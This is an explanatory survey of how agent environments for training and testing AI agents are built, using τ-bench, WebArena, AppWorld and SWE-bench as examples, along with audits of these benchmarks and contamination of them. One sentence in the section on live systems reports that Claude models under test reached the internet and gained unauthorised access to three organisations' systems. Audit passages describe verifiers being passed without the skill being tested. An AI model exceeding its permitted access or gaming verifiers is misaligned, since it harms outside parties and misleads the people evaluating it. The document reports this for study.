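# Hand-built and automatically synthesised environments for training AI agents

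## What an agent environment consists of, and four ways to make one

An agent environment is a software world in which an AI agent acts and sees the results of its actions. The agent is a language model connected to tools that let it query a database, run a command or click a button on a web page. Developers use environments to test agents and, increasingly, to train them, because a model has to learn tasks such as booking flights or repairing programs from the consequences of its actions, which a fixed collection of texts can't provide. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the research group Epoch AI. They report that mathematics and coding environments came first and that demand is now growing for copies of office software such as spreadsheets and customer databases.

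People can write these environments one at a time or use pipelines built around language models to produce them in bulk. Most current environments combine both methods.

### A shop with one order to cancel

For example, a small online shop has two orders in its database from a customer, Ana: a kettle that it has not yet sent and a lamp that arrived last week. Ana writes that she no longer wants the kettle. An agent has to cancel that order under the shop's refund rule, which allows cancellation only while an order is pending and refunds the original payment method. This is a simplified version of the retail shop that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built in *τ-bench* to test customer-service agents. Their shop has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders.

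| Part | What it is | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything that is true of the world at one moment | All records of customers, products and orders, including the kettle order's status, "pending" |
| Tools | The actions open to the agent | Find a customer, read an order, cancel a pending order |
| Transition rules | What each action does to the state, and what it returns | Cancelling a pending order changes its status and books a refund; trying to cancel a delivered one returns an error |
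| Starting data | The state when an attempt begins | Ana's account, her credit card, her two orders |
| Task | One goal, with a starting state and a verifier | Cancel the kettle order |
| Verifier | The program or model that decides whether, or how far, the agent accomplished the task | A comparison of the final database with the correct one: kettle cancelled, card refunded, lamp untouched |

In a successful attempt, the agent might find Ana by her email address, read both orders, see that the kettle is pending, ask her to confirm, call the cancellation tool and tell her when to expect the refund. The record of the agent's actions and the replies it receives is called a trajectory.

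An environment can enforce a rule in its code or only state it in a written policy. In τ-bench's shop, the program refuses to exchange an order that has not arrived. In τ-bench's airline, the cancellation rules appear only in the policy, and the booking system will carry out a forbidden cancellation if the agent requests one. The verifier can also miss some violations. An agent that cancels the kettle without asking Ana first breaks the shop's policy but still leaves the database in the correct state.

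Researchers formalise such a world as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the world is in a state *s*ₜ, which the agent cannot see in full. The agent chooses an action *a*ₜ from its history, meaning everything it has done and seen so far. The environment *E* then produces a new state and an observation:

(*s*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ₊₁) = *E*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

In the shop, *s*ₜ is the whole database and *o*ₜ might be the text of one order, so the agent learns that the kettle is pending only by looking it up. In the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the general version, in which the new state and the observation are drawn from probability distributions. τ-bench needs probabilities only for the customer, because a language model plays her and may phrase her answers differently each time, while the database always responds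 to the same call in the same way. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) therefore splits the hidden state into the database and the customer's side, including whatever she has not yet revealed.

People use the word "environment" differently, which matters when reading claims about how many a pipeline has made. Barber and Denain note that some developers mean a single software container with one task, while others mean a collection of containers with many tasks. A coding environment often holds one task, while a spreadsheet clone may support hundreds.

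### How a model learns from attempts

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the actions in good trajectories. Usually a stronger model, the teacher, attempts the tasks, and the verifier picks out the successful attempts. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) had a teacher attempt 363 office tasks and kept 3,000 trajectories that scored above 0.9. One good trajectory is enough to train on, so SFT remains practical where a reliable verifier is hard to write.

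In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks itself, and training raises the probability of the actions that led to high scores. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL algorithm, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an "advantage" equal to its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model tries to cancel Ana's kettle eight times and succeeds three times. The average score is 0.375, each success gets an advantage of about +1.21 and each failure about −0.72, and the update shifts the model towards what it did in the three successful attempts. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the attempts.

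If the model solves a task with probability *p*, the attempts in a group of *G* all succeed or all fail with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G* (Koyluoglu, 2026, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*). For eight attempts, that is under 1% when *p* is one half, and about 66% when *p* is 0.05 or 0.95. Many attempts are wasted this way in practice. On a pool of 37,970 mathematics problems, Koyluoglu found that a small model, before any RL, solved 51.4% of them either zero or eight times out of eight. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that used only such problems, 190 that a model had always or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, leaving the update driven mainly by a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version.

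Whether a task is unsolvable in this sense depends on the model as well as the task, so it can change during training. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested retiring a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Partial scores widen the range of usable tasks. For example, a verifier could give half marks to an agent that cancels the kettle order but refunds the wrong card. In a trial with four attempts per task, Mehta and colleagues saw a complete success on only 16.8% of tasks, but a score above zero on 82.7%. The higher figure somewhat overstates the benefit of partial scores, since it includes points for effort alone, such as calling several different tools.

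### Measuring a model and training one

τ-bench's shop comes with 115 tasks. For measurement that goes a fair way: if an agent can solve 60% of tasks of this sort, its score on a random 115 of them has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which is enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied 22 agent benchmarks, nine of them with between 33 and 307 tasks. These rank fixed combinations of a model and its surrounding software with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Rankings of the models alone are much shakier, at 0.15 to 0.84, but the remedy there is to try each model with more kinds of surrounding software; even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would add at most about 0.1. Benchmarks can often shrink, in fact. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, cut the number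 of tasks by 44–70% with little damage to the rankings.

Training uses up tasks. Those that the model always or never solves drop out immediately, and the rest become less useful with repetition. When Mehta and colleagues trained their model on the same 363 tasks a second and third time, its performance got worse, and they suspected overfitting. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) reports that a benchmark of 104 tasks was too small for stable RL, so its authors wrote 304 new tasks for training and kept the originals as a test. Automatic pipelines produce much larger pools. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026), for example, trained on 37,484 tasks.

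A few hundred tasks can still be useful. A single pass over Mehta and colleagues' 363, after SFT on the same tasks, raised scores on five outside benchmarks by 2.8 to 9.6 points. But adding tasks in one world helps only up to a point. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), going from 100 to 1,000 training prompts in a travel-planning environment raised success from 37.5% to 49.9%, while a larger set added less than a point and made the model worse on other tests. Training seems to be limited more by a lack of variety than by the number of tasks.

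Another reason to keep the two uses apart is that once a model has trained on a task, its score on that task no longer shows how well it can do a new one. Careful developers check for overlap between training and test tasks. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), for example, took coding tasks from a training collection of 4,578, removed those the model solved on all four tries, and compared the rest with three standard test sets. One set of environments can still serve both purposes if developers hold part of it back for testing, as *MintAct* (2026) did with its synthetic environments.

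### Why agents do not simply train on live systems

An agent could learn to cancel orders in a real shop, but the shop would have to permit it. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) reports that the tools outsiders can access often only read data, and that more complex services bring heavy overheads for deployment, logins and stability. Mehta and colleagues removed 27 of their original 430 tasks because the tasks either relied on outside services that limit how often a program may call them or did not run the same way each time.

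A live shop also has no reset. GRPO needs eight attempts at the same cancellation, each starting from a pending kettle order, but the first successful attempt cancels the order and starts the refund. An agent early in training will cancel the wrong orders, and real customers will not receive what they bought. Isolation from live systems can fail too, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models under test reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

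### Four ways to build the shop

**By hand.** In a hand-built environment, people wrote most of the software, tasks and verifiers, or selected and checked them. A developer designs the order table, writes the cancellation function and the refund rule, invents Ana's request and records what the database should contain afterwards. Yao and colleagues worked this way, though GPT-4 wrote most of the code that filled their database with customers. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times with an agent and checked those with little or no success for ambiguous instructions.

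A pipeline can **mine** an environment from existing material, most often a code repository and its history. Suppose the shop's software is public, and its history contains a change that stopped refunds from going to the wrong card. The pipeline restores the code from before that change, gets it to run, and gives the agent the task of fixing the fault. The tests that the developers wrote for their fix become the verifier, and their own change is the gold patch, the reference solution known to work. This task differs from the original because the agent fixes the cancellation function and never deals with Ana. *SETA* (2026) observes that pull requests, the proposed code changes that developers submit for review, supply natural supervision for work on repositories. A shop's order desk has no comparable public record.

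**Code-synthesised.** A language model writes the state, tools and rules as a program, which then runs without the model. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) made 191 environments this way in *EnvScaler*. For the shop, the model would start from a short description, plan the tables and rules, and write a Python class that stores the orders as data and has a "cancel" function to change them. It would then invent Ana and her orders before the task because, as Song and colleagues note, an agent cannot cancel an order that is not in the database. Finally, it would write small functions to check the end state.

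**Model-simulated.** This kind of environment needs no database. A language model receives the description of the cancellation tool and the conversation so far, and generates a plausible reply whenever the agent calls the tool, such as "order cancelled, refund in five to seven days". *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses a language model to generate the tasks, simulate the customer and the tools, and judge the result. A shop simulated this way needs no programming. But if the agent looks up the kettle order ten steps later, the simulator could wrongly answer "pending", because only its reading of the conversation keeps its replies consistent.

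The four kinds of environment overlap. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* turns the published interfaces of real services into Python functions, which is part mining and part code synthesis. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) generates fictional worlds from rules, without a language model, and fits none of the four kinds neatly. Li and colleagues divide environments more simply, by whether explicit code or a neural network computes the next state, which groups the first three kinds together and separates them from the simulated shop.

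### Four measures for comparing them

Construction cost is the money, labour and compute needed to obtain a usable environment or task. It includes the resources spent on any that are built and then discarded.

Extensibility is how easily developers can add tasks, tools or whole worlds while keeping the old ones working. For example, the shop might start accepting gift cards, with immediate refunds. A simulated shop may need only one more sentence in its instructions. In a programmed shop, a person or a model has to change the code and data, then check that the stored answers for existing tasks are still right.

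Scenario coverage is how fully an agent's training covers the range of situations it will meet. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of variation. In the shop example, new content would be another customer with another order, new structure would be different tools or a different layout of the order records, and a new world would be another business with its own data. A thousand cancellations in Ana's shop vary only the content.

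Fidelity is how closely an environment's behaviour, data and difficulty match those of the real system. A real shop, for example, has payment services that time out and customers with several accounts under different spellings of their name. Song and colleagues concede that their programs leave out delays, network problems and the error patterns of real systems. Li and colleagues judge that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that research on measuring diversity and fidelity lags behind.

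Transfer means improvement on tests whose environments were not used in training. High fidelity does not guarantee it, and it can occur without a close match. For example, Mehta and colleagues' 363 tasks included no software engineering, but the model trained on them gained 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real code repositories.

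## How environments are built by hand

People who build environments by hand usually reuse existing software, data and sometimes whole tasks, and make only what they cannot reuse. For WebArena, a set of copied websites, researchers installed existing software and wrote the tasks and answers themselves. AppWorld, which imitates everyday phone and web apps, also required researchers to build the simulated world itself. For SWE-bench, scripts gathered the tasks from public code repositories, and people later removed the unfair ones.

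### WebArena: working copies of familiar websites

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses websites meant to behave like real ones but stay the same from one experiment to the next. To decide which to copy, the team went through about 200 examples from their own browser histories, noted the goal of each, and sorted the sites into types. The four main types were online shops, discussion forums, code-hosting platforms and content management systems, where a shop's staff edit products and orders. The team built one site of each type from open-source software and filled it with data sampled from real sites. The code-hosting site, for example, is a version of GitLab that holds both popular projects with many open issues and small personal ones. They also added a map, a calculator, a scratchpad, user manuals and a copy of English Wikipedia.

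All of this runs in containers, software packages that start up identically on any machine, and a script resets the sites to their starting state. The agent works through a browser, so it has a dozen general actions, such as clicking, typing, scrolling and switching tabs, rather than a separate tool for each shop function. The sites also have user accounts with their own permissions and histories, so a question like "When was the last time I bought shampoo" has an answer, which the agent can find only by looking through past orders.

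The researchers explored the sites and then wrote the tasks themselves, though they could ask ChatGPT for ideas. Each task had to take more than one or two actions and be somewhat inventive, so "create a Reddit account" became "create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one". They wrote this task as a template, with blanks for the two site names. Their 241 templates produced 812 tasks. Filling in a blank differently sometimes changes the difficulty a lot. For example, copying one named code project is simple, but copying every project that Facebook owns means repeating the operation many times.

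Each task needed a verifier. For questions, people recorded the right answer, and the verifier checks whether the agent's answer is identical to it, contains it or, in GPT-4's judgement, means the same. For tasks that change something, a small program checks whether the change was made. If the agent had to ask a question on the New York forum, for example, the program opens the newest post and checks its forum and its text. A few tasks are impossible by design, such as finding the phone number of a shop that doesn't publish one, and the correct response is to report that the task can't be done.

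The authors and one outside annotator supplied the answers. Two people answered every question independently, and a third decided when they disagreed. Three of the authors, who knew JavaScript, wrote the checking programs. Five computer science graduate students then tried one task from each of 170 templates. They completed 78.24% of these tasks, taking 110 seconds per task on average. In half of their failures, they misread the request or left an answer or a form incomplete. The best GPT-4 agent of the time completed 14.41% of the full set of tasks.

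### AppWorld: nine apps and a hundred invented people

Trivedi and colleagues, who published AppWorld in 2024, also wrote its software. *ProST* (2025) describes it as simplified versions of nine applications, including Amazon, Gmail, Spotify, the payment app Venmo and the bill-splitting app Splitwise. The agent uses them by writing code rather than clicking on screens. Its code can call 457 functions, which read and change 101 database tables holding 370,000 rows about roughly 100 simulated people. The software has 1,780 unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour, which together run 98% of its code.

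The verifier is a separate set of hand-written checks. After an attempt, a program compares the final state of the database with several conditions that must hold if the agent did the job. If the task is to pay a flatmate back for dinner, the conditions might be that there is one new payment, to the right person, for the right amount. The result is the same whether the agent found the amount in an email or in the bill-splitting app, so the people who write the checks don't have to foresee every way of doing the task.

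AppWorld has 750 tasks, grouped into 250 scenarios of three. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports two scores, the share of tasks that pass all their tests and the share of scenarios in which all three tasks pass. The second is stricter because an agent that gets one version of a task right by luck will probably fail another. Most of the tasks are for testing. The larger test set has 417, some of them in applications that never appear in training, and the smaller has 168. That leaves 60 tasks for development and about a hundred for training (105 according to *ProST*, 90 according to *Explore More, Drift Less*).

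### SWE-bench: scripts collect, people select

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from existing software projects instead of inventing tasks or writing new software. Scripts filtered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories in two stages. The first kept changes that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that also altered the project's tests. The second ran those tests before and after each change, and kept a candidate only if at least one test went from failing to passing and nothing crashed. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in 40 of the original pull requests. The agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests.

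The worlds are real projects, with an average of 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files. The gold patch edits 33 lines on average. The verifier also runs a median of 51 further tests to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The team emphasised that their method needs "minimal human intervention" and works on any Python repository. The original SWE-bench is therefore a mined environment in the terms used here, and later projects have scaled up the same procedure.

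A script can check that a test fails before a fix and passes after it, but not whether a programmer who had read only the issue could have known what the test would require. For example, one SWE-bench task starts from a report that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignores an option called "copy". The project's developers discussed the report and decided to retire the option, with a warning to users. The hidden test checks for the exact wording of that warning, which the developers settled on in a discussion the agent never sees.

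OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and the SWE-bench team used human reviewers to remove such tasks. OpenAI's engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks to use as an entrance test for annotators. Then 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people working separately on each. They graded each task from 0 to 3 on how badly its description lacked detail and how likely its tests were to reject a good solution. A grade of 2 or more from any reviewer was enough to remove a task. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and 68.3% were removed in all. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

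GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Part of that increase came from easier tasks, because human selection left a smaller share of long ones. Annotators had estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 45 of the 500 tasks kept (9%), even though OpenAI kept as many long tasks as it could. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if selection had made the suite fairer by removing many impossible tasks.

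### τ-bench and Terminal-Bench 2.0

τ-bench, the source of the retail shop in the previous section, combines a written policy with a simulated customer. People wrote the scenarios that set out who the customer is and what she wants. Besides the 115 retail tasks there are 50 for an airline. Because the customer's wording varies, Yao and colleagues also measure pass^*k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task would have a pass^8 of only 43%.

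Each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 has its own container rather than sharing a world with the others, and the agent works by typing commands. The subjects range from scientific computing to security and system administration. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), a task consists of an instruction, the container, a set of tests and a reference solution that shows the task is possible. Merrill and Shaw (2025) introduced this version partly because users had found faults in the first. One of the old tasks was to download a YouTube video, but YouTube keeps changing its defences against bots, so a working solution could soon fail. People checked every task in the new version by hand, with help from language models.

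### What the human work buys

The clearest benefit of building environments by hand is that the goals are ones somebody might have. WebArena's researchers chose its sites based on what they had been doing online, and every SWE-bench task began with a problem that a user or developer had with the software. Specialist knowledge also matters, because an author has to know what a proper solution looks like to write a good security task and a test that checks for one.

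Builders also keep the data consistent. In AppWorld, the same group of simulated people uses all nine applications, so a flatmate in the phone's contact list has to be the same person in the payment app. WebArena copies products, reviews and code histories from real sites, so much of its data is already consistent.

People can settle cases on which reasonable judges disagree, and the two projects that describe their procedure took opposite approaches. Zhou and colleagues had a third person decide and kept the task. OpenAI dropped any task that drew even one serious objection, and acknowledged that this would remove some good tasks. The first approach suits a small team that has to write each task from scratch. OpenAI could use the second because the scripts had already produced far more tasks than it needed.

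Hand-built environments are still being made, with more variety than before. *WebArena-Pro*, a 2026 suite, has 300 tasks across 20 self-hosted applications, with audio and video as well as text and images. People write its tasks in a purpose-built interface.

### Audits of SWE-bench Verified

Hand-built tasks and verifiers can still be wrong, despite the human attention they receive. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular benchmark suites. Seven had verifiers that could misjudge an attempt, and seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the skill being tested, or could not pass even with it.

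SWE-bench Verified had the most thorough human screening of the suites described here, but its sponsor, OpenAI, has since abandoned it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82.

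The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accept only one way of writing the solution. In a task from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the issue never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things the description leaves out. One such task is based on a fix to the mathematics library SymPy that dealt with three reported issues. The task describes only the third, but its tests cover all three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

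OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to be faulty, so the figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole suite. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 82 of the 500 would be faulty, or 16%. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that the rate was between 5% and 10%, reasoning that the projects' maintainers had accepted every fix and that three annotators had vetted every task. OpenAI's count suggests that this estimate was too low, unless the two groups meant quite different things by a faulty task.

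These faults make agents look worse than they are, but others make them look better. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the Verified tasks with incorrect patches because the tests missed important cases. They say this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Some tasks are also hard to run. Epoch AI uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own machines, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

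OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to the news site NeuronFeed, the company then audited it too and found faults that could distort the results in about 30% of its 731 public tasks. The faults again included tests that check for unstated details and prompts that omit what the tests require. Mehta and colleagues used SWE-bench Pro as one of their tests of transfer.

### Audits of τ-bench

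In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every τ-bench task by hand and judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones lacked necessary detail. In a typical case, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" when she has two on file, and the verifier accepts only one of them.

Some of the answer keys were wrong. The airline's policy allows compensation for a delay only if the customer changes or cancels the booking, but in one task the answer key included a $150 certificate for a customer who did neither. An agent could pass this task only by breaking the policy. In a test, an agent that followed the policy would lose a point, but in reinforcement learning the error would train the agent to break the rules. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors limited the best possible score to roughly 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop.

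Their repairs included correcting the keys and adding detail to the instructions. Where several outcomes were acceptable, they listed them all. One airline customer wants to cancel a trip and rebook, for example, and is entitled to free bags. The old key accepted a booking with no bags, while the new one accepts zero, three, six or nine. They then tested three models on both versions of the airline tasks, averaging over three runs:

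| Model | Original airline tasks | Repaired airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moves from last place to first. Fifty tasks are a small sample. Fuller instructions also make a task easier as well as fairer, so some of the score increase is unrelated to wrong answer keys. But the change in ranking is a problem for anyone who used the original scores to choose between these models.

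Other audits reach similar conclusions. Princeton HAL, an agent leaderboard at Princeton University, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks on its *Benchmark* page and bases its main results on the other 26. Some of the faulty tasks refer to dates that have already passed, which makes the requested action impossible.

Zhu and colleagues found a different weakness. Some τ-bench customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, read the rule and refuse. This leaves the database unchanged, as does doing nothing. When Zhu and colleagues tested a program that returned only empty responses, it passed 38% of the airline tasks, slightly more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o.

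In March 2026 τ-bench's maintainers released corrected task sets in a new version, τ³-bench, and they now mark the original code as outdated.

### Audits of WebArena and Terminal-Bench

WebArena also passes some wrong answers and fails some right ones. Some of its verifiers only check that the right answer appears somewhere in the response, so an agent can pass by listing several answers. Zhu and colleagues calculate that problems with this kind of text matching inflate scores by 5.2%. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports that a manual review corrected 71 tasks with wrong labels, whose errors ranged from spelling mistakes to contradictions that changed the result. It also reports that changes made during one task can affect the next, despite the reset script. WebArena-Pro avoids this by running each task in isolation.

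In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) study the opposite error, rejecting good work. They ran GPT-5.5 in four set-ups on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 tasks, and reviewed the failed attempts by hand. In each set-up, they found between 9 and 14 successes that had been marked as failures. Correcting these raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Many of the answers were right but in the wrong format. Because they rechecked only failures, their review could only raise scores and would have missed any false successes.

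The corrections also change the conclusion. When Gan and colleagues raised the number of actions allowed from 15 to 25 in one pair of runs, the automatic score fell from 49 tasks to 43. After human review, the scores were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent harm from allowing more actions came from verifier errors.

*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks in the suite, rewrote unclear instructions, replaced the loose text matching and added database checks wherever an agent is supposed to change something. With one baseline agent, these changes cut wrongly rejected attempts by about 11%. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, the new answer format requires the agent to name the type of operation it performed and give a specific status, such as "permission denied", where the original accepted a general "N/A" for anything impossible.

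An environment can still lose parts after its tasks have been repaired. *Web$hell* (2026) tested agents on the repaired version and had to leave out 23 of the 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia those tasks depend on could no longer be downloaded.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 needed its first large repair after six months, despite careful checking. Terminal-Bench (2026) announced fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks, and the Claude Code agent running Opus 4.6 improved by 12.1% after the fixes. The maintainers now treat revision as routine. For version 4.0, they fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, and their announcement describes benchmarks as "complex simulations that contain bugs and need to be maintained".

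A task author knows what the task is supposed to mean and may not notice what the text leaves out. Many of these faults became apparent only when strong agents kept failing a task for no obvious reason, or passed it in a way the author had not expected. This makes it hard to check a suite fully before releasing it.

### Contamination

A sound task can still fail as a test if a model's training data included the answer. This is called contamination, and SWE-bench is particularly exposed to it because its issues, code and fixes were public before the benchmark was made. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of contamination by comparing how models did on tasks from before 2023 and on later ones. Most models did about equally well on both, which the researchers found encouraging. OpenAI warned in 2024 that the internet text used to train models probably included some of the tasks.

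By 2026 there was direct evidence that models had memorised some Verified tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the full details of each task and up to 15 turns of conversation to find out what another model remembered. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and all three could reproduce a gold patch or exact details of a task. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. The test didn't measure how much memorisation had raised the models' scores.

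Contamination can also help a model pass unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning correctly stated that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who didn't know this would have had no reason to include it, so the task rewarded models for having been trained on Django's history.

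Writing tasks by hand gives some protection because the solutions don't already exist, but that protection weakens once people publish answers. Two of the eight tasks that Terminal-Bench removed for version 4.0 had public solutions. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, and concedes that this takes a lot of resources. Keeping tasks private also makes it harder for outsiders to find faults. Outsiders found many of the faults in τ-bench and WebArena, which they could do because the tasks and answer keys were public.

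## Automatic construction of coding and terminal environments

Scripts found the candidate tasks for SWE-bench, but people still had to work out how to install each project and run its tests. This limited early collections to a handful of well-known repositories. Language models can now do most of this setup, so pipelines collect tasks from thousands of repositories. Models can also add bugs to working code or write new command-line tasks for agents.

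### From a code change to a task

If the online shop's software is on GitHub, a site that hosts public code, a pipeline can turn the fix for misdirected refunds into a task in seven steps:

1. Scripts search GitHub's public records for a pull request that the project accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests.
2. They split the pull request into the gold patch and the changes to the tests.
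3. They restore the repository to its state before the fix.
4. A language model works out which commands install the software and run its tests.
5. The pipeline builds a container that holds the code and everything it depends on.
6. It runs the tests twice, first with only the new tests added and then with the gold patch as well. It keeps the task if at least one test fails the first time and passes the second.
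7. The text of the issue becomes the problem statement, or a model writes one.

A test that fails before the fix and passes after it is a fail-to-pass test. In the shop, such a test might cancel an order for a customer with two cards and check which card received the refund. As in SWE-bench, the verifier also keeps the tests that pass both times. Running the tests before and after the fix shows that the software works in its container, the fault is present and a solution exists, but not that the issue is clear enough.

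The pipeline has to read the result of each test by name. A simpler check is the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends to signal success or failure, but the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that an environment can pass this check without ever running the intended tests.

### SWE-rebench V2

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to 20 programming languages. Ordinary scripts still find the changes, restore the code and run the tests. Language models write a basic container for each language, install each repository, write the small programs that extract test results from its logs, judge whether the issue is clear, and label each task's likely faults. The table shows how many pull requests remained after each stage.

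| Stage | Pull requests | Repositories | Share of pull requests kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 | 145,306 | |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 | 29% |
| Also has a linked issue | 805,598 | 50,797 | 9% |
| Repository is active enough to be worth installing | 583,809 | 21,692 | 72% |
| Installation works and a test goes from failing to passing | 41,349 | 4,006 | 7% |
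| Issue text is clear | 32,079 | 3,617 | 78% |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. Most of the others dropped out before any model was involved, because 71% don't touch the tests and most of the rest have no linked issue to serve as a problem statement. To recover some of the pull requests without issues, the team went back to the repositories it had already installed and had a model write the missing descriptions. This produced over 120,000 further tasks, which come with installation instructions instead of ready-built containers.

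The fourth row of the table shows a cost-saving measure. In popular languages, the team considered only repositories with at least 25 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and at least 15 closed issues. This left 2,144 of 10,548 Python repositories, but they held 82% of the candidate tasks.

The pipeline itself loses the most candidate tasks at installation. An agent tries to install each repository's version from its latest candidate task by reading the documentation, running commands and responding to errors. The pipeline then reuses the commands for every other task from that repository. Only 18% of the repositories produced a working task. The share of pull requests that did was even smaller, probably in part because the commands fail on older versions of a repository.

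In a trial on 103 repositories that people had already installed, the best agent reproduced the human result 27.1% of the time on a single attempt, but it succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 62.7% of the repositories. Badertdinov and colleagues allowed one attempt per repository to save computing time, so more attempts could recover many of the missing tasks.

Yield also depends on the programming language. About 4.6% of the Python candidates that reached the installation stage became tasks, compared with 6.3% for Go. Go has standard tools for installing dependencies and running tests, which may explain its advantage. C and C++ are harder to handle because the agent has to recompile the program after every patch and projects use several different test runners. Python supplied 21.6% of the final tasks and Go 20.6%, followed by JavaScript, TypeScript and Rust. Java isn't among the leading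 languages, although it had more candidates than JavaScript.

In the last stage, three language models read each issue, and the pipeline keeps the task only if all three find it clear enough. The team checked a single model's judgments, using the chosen prompt, against the human labels from SWE-bench Verified. Human reviewers agreed with 83% of the model's vague flags, but the model flagged only 10% of the issues that the reviewers considered vague. Requiring three approvals should catch more, but many unclear tasks probably remain.

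Seven leading models then attempted 300 of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, solving 25.2% overall, 36.1% in Python and 15.0% in Go. Some failures were due to flaws in the tasks, such as tests that required names the issue didn't mention, or issues that relied on a web page the agent couldn't open. The team kept these tasks in the collection and labelled them so that users can decide whether to train on them. The team didn't train an agent itself, so the effect of those choices is unknown.

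### What changed from the earlier versions

The same group, at the cloud company Nebius, had already built two collections, both limited to Python. Nebius' *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents* describes the first, SWE-bench Extra, which used one fixed installation script for every project. For the second, *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) replaced the script with a language model that reads files such as the project's README and writes installation commands.

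| | SWE-bench Extra | SWE-rebench | SWE-rebench V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation method | One script for all projects | Commands that a model writes after reading the project's files | An agent that tries commands in a container |
| Languages | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Candidates for installation | 110,000 | 153,400 | 583,809 |
| Candidates that passed the test check | 6,411 (5.8%) | 21,336 (13.9%) | 41,349 (7.1%) |

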